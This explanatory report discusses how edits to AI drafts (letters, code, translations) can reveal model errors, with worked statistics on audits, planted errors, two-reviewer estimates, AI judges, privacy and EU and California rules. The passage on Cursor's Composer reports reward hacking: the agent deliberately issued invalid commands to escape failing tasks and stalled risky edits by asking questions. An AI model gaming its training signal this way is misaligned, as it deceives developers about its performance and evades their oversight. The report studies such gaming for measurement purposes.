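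The models' labels were identical in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from the labels' influence on the people who checked them. Neither score is a reliable measure of accuracy, though, because the themes were subjective and people working alone often disagreed. Experts labelling plain facts might be less easily influenced. A developer can measure the effect by having a separate group label some of the same items without seeing the model's labels.

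### What a draft and its correction can teach

A developer can train a model to write letters like the office's finished ones, but can see what the clerk changed only if the office also keeps the drafts. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on pairs of drafts and edited texts. The model can learn to produce the edited text, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that need as few edits as possible. In the paper's tests with simulated users, combining these methods worked better than using one alone.

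Their approach assumes that people edit a draft because it is deficient, and that more edits mean a worse draft. The clerk's letter fits neither assumption, because her harmless change to the greeting takes two word edits and correcting the date takes only one. A draft that nobody edits has an edit cost of zero, so it counts as perfect even if the clerk missed an error.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early writing assistant that explicitly treats edits as evidence of the user's preferences and learns from them without retraining. After the user makes more than a minimal edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points". The assistant stores this description with the document that prompted it. For each new request, it finds the most similar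 past documents, combines up to five of their descriptions and adds the result to its instructions.

The researchers tested the assistant on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. They gave the simulated user a style for each type of source, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia articles or an informal tone for emails to friends. GPT-4 judged whether each draft fitted the style and edited it only if it didn't. The best versions of the assistant cut the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

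The version that did best on emails inferred a description closest to the correct style only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An assistant can evidently save a lot of editing without inferring very accurately why the user edits.

The simulated user's instructions covered only style, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant would learn to make fewer factual errors. If a clerk corrected a date, the method would prompt a language model for the preference that explained the change, and any answer would be misleading. One safeguard is that the method stores preferences in plain words that a user can read and change.

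### Guessing what the programmer wanted

Code is a harder test of what a model can learn from an edit. Liang and colleagues' DECODE dataset records how programmers edited AI suggestions after accepting them. The researchers gave models a suggestion and the programmer's first edit, and asked them to predict the final code. A model that could do this might finish a repair the programmer had started.

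The researchers wrote 15 problems based on real edits, where they could judge whether a prediction followed the programmer's intention. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.71 out of 1 and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0.69. The best small model the researchers had trained on DECODE scored 0.53.

In 71% of their errors, the leading models undid the programmer's edit and went back to something like the original suggestion. If a programmer had changed `>` to `>=` to include today's inspections, a model that did this would put the bug back. The large models also changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same, compared with 1.5 for the small trained ones. In one problem, the programmer was only adding a comment, but DeepSeek rewrote the loop below it. In 26% of their errors, the small models instead left the code exactly as it was after the programmer's first edit.

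Training on DECODE helped least with edits that changed what the code did, even though these were the most common type in the data. The models improved more at predicting new names, changed values and added comments. If this holds elsewhere, a model trained on edits may learn programmers' habits more easily than their fixes to logic. Fifteen problems are too few to settle this. The real code came without tests, so for that code the researchers could measure only how closely a prediction resembled what the programmer eventually wrote. They caution that a closer match doesn't prove the code is better.

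### Products trained on what users accept

Several code editors now train their models on users' behaviour. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how this works for Cursor's suggestions, using a simplified scoring rule. The model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is a, the average score for showing a suggestion is 0.75a − 0.25(1 − a), or a − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Under this rule, the model still gets the full 0.75 points when the programmer accepts the line with `>` and fixes it a minute later.

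GitHub first used finished pull requests to train a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and it performed worse than a general-purpose model with no special training. Finished code leaves out intermediate and abandoned edits, and contains almost no examples of when to leave code alone. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from staff volunteers, and a model trained on those did better. This is evidence that final versions alone omit much of what a model can learn from edits.

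Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* announced a similar model for another code editor. All three companies reported a higher acceptance rate as a sign of success.

| Product | Acceptance rate | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | +28% | −21% |
| GitHub's next edit suggestions, November 2025 | +26.5% | −24.5% |
| Zed's Zeta2 | +30% | Not given |

The first two models also made fewer suggestions. Cursor's users saw 21% fewer suggestions and accepted a 28% larger share of them, so the total they accepted rose by only about 1%. The same calculation for GitHub gives a fall of about 4%. Users benefited from many fewer unwanted interruptions, but the figures don't show whether the code they accepted contained fewer bugs. When GitHub announced that it would also train on individual customers' data, it cited higher acceptance rates among the benefits of training on Microsoft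 employees' data.

For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor uses signals that arrive after a user accepts an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after training, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These signals come closer to measuring errors than acceptance does, but an edit with a bug that nobody notices still improves both figures.

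Composer also found ways to score well without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It later learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the scoring. A developer who looked only at the quality of the remaining edits might have thought the agent was making fewer mistakes.

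### Fewer edits without fewer errors

Training on edits can reduce errors even if nobody counts them, because the developer needs only pairs of drafts and corrected versions, not a record of which edits fixed errors. However, the resulting fall in the edit rate is a poor measure of how many errors the training removed. In the housing-office example, staff changed 26% of the letters, and almost half of those changes were preference edits. If a new model learns all of the staff's preferences but makes as many errors as before, the edit rate falls to 14%. If another model makes half as many errors but learns none of the preferences, the edit rate falls only to 20.5%. A developer who compared the two models by edit rate would choose the one that makes twice as many errors.

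Preferences can also do harm when a model applies them to everyone. A model that learned from "Dear Amina" to use first names might address a stranger that way in an eviction notice.

Amazon's experiment had mixed results. For Hindi, Dhaipule and colleagues deliberately selected corrections that modernised the style or tidied the punctuation. Their method made the model less likely to produce either the old draft or its correction, especially the draft, while keeping the model close to its own translations. The share of segments that passed each check rose by 20.9 points for style and 16.5 for fluency but fell by 5.4 for accuracy, partly because the model simplified sentences too much. Human reviewers found a smaller fall in accuracy, of 3.5 points, mostly because the model left minor phrases untranslated. Company policy prevented the researchers from publishing the pass rates themselves,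 so readers can't tell how many segments still failed.

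## Ways to recover the lost signal

In the housing-office example, staff fixed 140 errors and the developer received seven reports. To learn about the other 133, and about the 60 errors that staff missed, the developer would need evidence that products don't usually record. Six methods could supply some of that evidence.

| Method | What it records | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the draft with the final version | Changes made up to a chosen step | Edit rate, e |
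| Ask people why they edited | Reasons for a random sample of edits | Share of outputs with an error that someone fixed, p × d |
| Audit random samples | Whether edited and unedited drafts were right | p, d and q |
| Plant errors | How many known errors people catch | d |
| Use two reviewers | Which errors each of them finds | Number of errors, including those both missed |
| Use an AI judge | A verdict on every output, with human checks on some | p |

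### Comparing drafts with final versions

The easiest method is to keep the model's draft and compare it with the version that someone sends, commits or signs. Software can do the comparison, so the main difficulties are storing the text and getting permission to keep it. The comparison gives an edit rate, which counts edits made for preference as well as corrections of errors.

The developer must decide how long to track edits to the text. A longer window than the ten minutes that Nam and colleagues used at Google would catch more late corrections, but also more edits that are new work. Letters are simpler, because the clerk stops changing a letter when she sends it. A commit is less final, since the programmer may not notice the missing inspections until the next morning.

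It also helps to log where each change came from. Google's editor recorded whether text came from typing, pasting or an automatic formatter, among other sources, and fewer than 1% of edits had no source. Without this information, a formatter that adjusts the spacing of a hundred lines could look like a person making a hundred corrections. Still, the researchers had to discard many data points when they combined the editor's logs with the AI tool's, because the two sets of logs recorded events at different levels of detail.

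If the clerk pastes her draft into another company's word processor, neither vendor can compare the draft with the finished letter, but her employer might be able to. A program on the office's mail server could compare each outgoing letter with the drafts she received that day and pair those that share most of their wording. It would miss letters she printed and misclassify completely rewritten drafts as abandoned.

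### Records of who wrote each line

Git, which many projects use to store their code's history, can show who last changed a line but not whether a person or an AI made the change, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for recording this. Each entry labels a range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can include the model's name and a link to the conversation. It can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the text, which helps software recognise lines that someone has moved.

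The format is still a draft. Its partners include the makers of the coding agents Devin and Jules, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*. In April 2026, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from software teams.

Agent Trace would only partly solve silent correction. If the programmer changes `>` to `>=`, the line could be labeled "mixed", but that label also covers a person's code that an AI has edited. The entry doesn't include the earlier version of the line, so anyone looking for the error would need the linked conversation, and the link is optional. Cursor also says the format isn't meant to assess the quality of an AI's contributions.

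The open-source tool Git AI tracks human and agent edits separately as code is written. Before an agent edits a file, the tool saves a checkpoint and attributes any changes since the last one to the human. After the edit, it saves another and attributes the new changes to the agent. When the programmer commits the code, Git AI condenses the checkpoints into a note listing which lines came from each agent session.

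The checkpoints could reveal the repair, because the agent's `>` and the programmer's `>=` are in separate checkpoints. But Git AI keeps the checkpoints on the programmer's machine, and the note covers only the code she committed. To see the agent's original line later, someone would have to open the session linked in the note.

Git AI is now part of OpenAI, so a model developer owns one of the tools that can record these corrections. OpenAI doesn't automatically get the data, because the tool works offline without a login and customers can keep the sessions on their own machines or servers.

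Even complete records can produce different headline figures. In SWE-chat, 59% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit. Baumann and colleagues also calculate a survival rate of 65%, which doesn't penalise agents for replacing their own code.

### Asking why people edited

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reliably determine a programmer's intent without asking. A product could ask users about a small random sample of their edits. After the clerk sends a letter she has changed, the software might ask whether anything in the draft was wrong and let her answer "yes", "no" or "not sure".

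Suppose staff are asked about 52 of the 260 edited letters and say 28 of the drafts were wrong. That is 54%, and multiplying it by the edit rate of 26% suggests staff fixed an error in about 14% of all letters. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10.5% to 17.5%. At ten seconds per answer, the questions take staff less than nine minutes in total.

The answers can't reveal errors that staff missed. They may also mislead if many people ignore the question, even if the people asked were chosen at random. If only 26 people answer and 14 of them say the draft was wrong, the true share for all 52 letters could be from 27% to 77%, depending on what the others would have said.

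Google PAIR warns that people who see no benefit in giving feedback may give meaningless answers if feedback is compulsory. It suggests keeping requests to a minimum, making them easy to dismiss and telling people what their answer will change. In its example, a running app displays a message that the next route it recommends won't include hills. Paying for answers can increase their number, but it is expensive over time and may lower their quality.

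Asking the clerk about an edit while she is writing would interrupt her, but a week later she may have forgotten the letter. If every edit prompted a question, she might leave small faults uncorrected to avoid being asked.

Software teams already write down some of their reasons for correcting code when they review each other's work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, a larger share of code updates needed revisions, and reviews took longer and involved more comments. An agent's developer could learn a lot from those comments if the firms shared them. But some would be about style, and reviewers don't see the errors a programmer fixed before asking for a review.

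### Auditing edited and unedited letters

An audit can also find errors that staff missed. Suppose an expert takes 100 random drafts from the 260 that staff edited and 100 from the 740 they left alone. She checks each against the engineer's schedule and the tenant's file, and finds errors in 54 of the edited drafts and 8 of the others. The estimated error rate is

p = 0.26 × 0.54 + 0.74 × 0.08 = 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20.

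The weights are necessary because edited drafts make up half of the sample but only about a quarter of the letters. Without the weights, the expert would report 62 errors in 200 drafts, or 31%.

The standard error is √(0.26² × 0.54 × 0.46/100 + 0.74² × 0.08 × 0.92/100), or about 0.024, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 25%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unedited drafts, because each one in the sample represents more letters. If the expert checked another 100 unedited drafts and found errors at the same rate, the margin of error would shrink from 4.7 percentage points to 3.8.

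The same audit can estimate the detection rate, d, and the rate of preference edits, q. If the expert also reads the final letters and confirms that staff fixed every error in the edited drafts she sampled, d is 0.14/0.20, or 0.70. The other edited drafts were already correct, so q is 0.12/0.80, or 0.15. The estimate of d is uncertain because eight errors in 100 unedited drafts are compatible with about 30 to 110 missed errors in all 740, which would put d between 0.56 and 0.82.

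Checking 200 draft letters at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours. Only someone with access to the office's files can do it, which usually rules out the model's developer. The auditor shouldn't know which drafts staff edited, since she might look harder for errors in those.

Small audits often miss rare errors. If one letter in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a simple random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including one. Auditors also overlook errors, as the annotators of the dictated medical notes did.

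### Planting errors in everyday work

If staff catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate, d, is about 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.81. If the office also knows from audits or staff's answers that people fixed 140 errors, it can divide 140 by d to estimate the total number of errors. This gives an estimate of 200, with a range of about 173 to 250 based on the confidence interval for d.

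Planting errors in the assistant's output is especially useful for monitoring. A few each month could reveal that staff are catching fewer mistakes, even if a falling edit rate makes the assistant seem to improve.

The choice of planted errors matters, as the experiments with physicians and translators showed. An office that planted only misspelled names would overestimate how many wrong notice periods its staff catch. It could instead plant real errors from earlier audits, in about the same proportions as the model makes them.

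A planted error could also harm someone if the clerk misses it. One safeguard is for the software to hold the letter when she presses Send, restore the correct date and tell her what she missed. Airport screening software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener that the weapon wasn't real.

A hold is less reliable in a hospital, where a nurse might read a draft before the doctor approves it. Practice cases with invented patients are safer, although doctors may recognise them and take more care than usual. Hired testers, like those in Anthropic's study, also avoid the risk.

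Staff should agree in advance to having errors planted, without knowing when one will appear. The warning may make them more careful, in which case the measured detection rate would overstate the rate in offices that don't plant errors. Tenants and patients are harder to ask, and few would have a reason to accept a deliberate mistake in their own letter, so the office should never let a planted error reach them.

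### Comparing two reviewers

Developers can estimate how many errors two reviewers both missed by comparing the errors each one found. Suppose two experts mark errors in the same drafts without seeing each other's work. The first finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists.

The second expert found 40 of the first expert's 60 errors, so she seems to catch about two thirds of them. If the 50 errors she found are also two thirds of the total, there are 50 × 60/40 = 75 errors. The experts found 70 between them, which leaves about five that both missed. The 95% confidence interval for the total is 70 to about 81. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many in the next are marked.

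The calculation assumes that the second expert is no more likely to find an error the first expert found than one the first expert missed. In practice, both will probably find the easy ones. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each expert catches 90% of the 50 easy ones and 30% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 60, and on average they have 45 in common. The estimate is 60 × 60/45 = 80, which is 20 too low.

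Estimating the numbers of easy and hard errors separately would correct this, but only if someone can sort them. It wouldn't help with errors that neither expert can recognise, such as breaches of a new rule that neither has heard of. Those errors have no effect on either list or on the overlap. Experts with different training are less likely to share such gaps in knowledge.

The estimate can also be too high. If one expert concentrates on dates and the other on names, their lists will overlap very little, which inflates the estimate. Both should check for every kind of error.

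The clerk can serve as one of the reviewers, which saves money. An auditor marks the errors in a sample of drafts without seeing the final letters, and the office then checks what share of those errors the clerk fixed. That share is an estimate of d, the fraction of all errors that the clerk fixes, but it will be too high if the auditor and the clerk tend to miss the same errors.

### AI judges with human checks

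An AI judge can read every letter at little cost, but its verdicts need correcting. Suppose it flags 24% of the tens of thousands of letters an office's staff drafted in a year. Experts check a random sample of 200 and find errors in 40, while the judge flags 46 of the same letters. The judge therefore overstates the error rate in the sample by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the year is 21%.

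The more often the judge agrees with the experts about individual letters, the more it helps. Without a judge, checking 200 letters gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The margin falls to about 4.4 points if the judge disagrees with the experts on 20 of the 200 letters, and to 2.7 if it disagrees on eight. A judge that is right on 90% of the letters may save less human work than its accuracy suggests.

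Baumann and colleagues tested several models, each with several wordings of the instructions, against experts' labels and used the best combination of model and wording for each task. They still caution that language models are not reliable annotators. A developer who chooses a judge this way should test it on fresh labels, because the best of many candidates may have scored well partly by luck. The developer should also repeat the check whenever the model that writes the drafts changes.

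Even a well-calibrated judge can't make up for missing records. In SWE-chat, the judge gave sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions had gone unrecorded because users abandoned them, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. With 30% missing, it would be 51.2.

Experts and the judge also need the same facts as the clerk. If they can't see the engineer's schedule, they will probably all accept 14 March and so agree on the wrong answer.

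### Objections from the people being measured

Records detailed enough to reveal a model's errors can also reveal which clerk missed them. Git AI's notes, for example, include the human author of each session, and they go to the shared repository with the code. A manager could use such records to rank staff, and workers have good reason to object.

A developer needs error rates for its model, not for individual users, so the software can leave out names and combine results across a team. Google PAIR recommends asking permission before logging behaviour, but people who check less carefully may be more likely to refuse, which would bias the results. Secret monitoring would still be worse for staff, and it could make them less willing to report the errors they notice.

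To protect tenants' details, a program on the housing office's own computers could compare drafts with letters, then send the developer only the totals, such as 1,000 drafts and 260 edits. It could also use a small local model to sort the edits into repairs and preferences, although someone would have to check a sample of the labels.

Totals can still identify people in an office with a single clerk. One remedy is to withhold figures for small groups, and another is to add random noise. To add noise, the software could toss a virtual coin for each edited letter. On heads, it would report truthfully whether the clerk fixed an error, and on tails it would report "yes" or "no" at random. If 54% of the edited letters had an error, about 52% of the reports would be "yes". The developer could recover the true figure as (0.52 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.54, but couldn't be sure whether any individual letter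 had an error. The noise would make the margin of error about twice as wide.

A more serious drawback of sending only totals is that the developer would learn how often the model makes mistakes but not what they are, and so would have little information for fixing them. An office could provide a few examples with the names removed, or write new ones with the same kind of mistake.

Translators' edits are a less reliable measure of model errors when they affect pay. A translator who earns more for each edit has a reason to rewrite good sentences, while one whose agency treats frequent edits as a sign of slowness has a reason to leave bad sentences alone. The agency could promise not to use edit records to set rates, but it would still have the records and control pay. Translators might find it easier to trust an outside body that collected the data and published only averages.

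Vendors and staff can also game these measures. A vendor could lower its edit rate by making drafts awkward to edit or offering them only for simple letters. Staff who find a planted error could warn colleagues. A random audit is harder to game if someone picks the sample after the letters have gone out, because neither the vendor nor the staff can tell in advance which letters the auditor will read.

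### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some monitoring of systems it classifies as high-risk. A system that helps decide who qualifies for public benefits could be high-risk, but an assistant that drafts letters about boiler inspections probably isn't.

Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the systems, or from other sources. A provider could meet this duty with audits or by comparing drafts with final versions, but the article doesn't require either method or mention corrections by users.

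Deployers must monitor the system and inform providers and authorities of any risks or incidents, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. An error that a worker fixes in five seconds may not seem like a risk or an incident. Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, where those logs are under their control, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Such a log might contain the system's draft of a letter but not the version a clerk sent from another program. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also tell workers and their representatives.

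Lawmakers have postponed many of these rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready for the original date of 2 August 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

| What is due | Current date |
|---|---|
| European Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template | 2 September 2027 |
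| Main duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI under the product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The delay covers deployers' duties but not the provider's monitoring duty, which is in a different chapter. The monitoring is meant to check that systems meet requirements that don't apply yet, so the duty will probably have little effect until they do. Most other high-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly.

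Deployers may also need evidence that their human checks work. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart doesn't prove that anyone is overseeing a system. It recommends naming the reviewer, stating when that person should intervene, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A housing office could do all of this and still not know how many wrong dates its staff had corrected.

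### California's count of human takeovers

California went further when companies began testing self-driving cars on public roads with a human driver ready to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles required the companies to file annual reports of "disengagements", cases in which the self-driving mode ended because the technology had failed or because the driver needed to take control for safety. The reports put on public record corrections that only the driver and the company would otherwise have known about.

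Google's first report, covering September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements. In 272 of them, the car had detected a failure, and in the other 69 the driver had decided to take over. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13. A similar test would be useful for AI drafts, to work out what would have happened if nobody had corrected them. The clerk's employer could test each edit this way and would find that a tenant who received the original letter would have waited at home on the wrong day.

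The reports were a poor way to compare companies. Each company decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety, much as a vendor might decide which edits count as repairs. Miles per disengagement depended on the route as well as the technology, because a car on quiet suburban roads would need less help than one in central San Francisco.

Publishing the figures also gave companies a reason to reduce takeovers, whether or not their cars had improved. A car looked worse with a cautious driver who took over early than with one who waited. The disengagement count also left out the times when a driver should have taken over but didn't. Some of those ended in collisions, which companies had to report separately, but many would have gone unnoticed.
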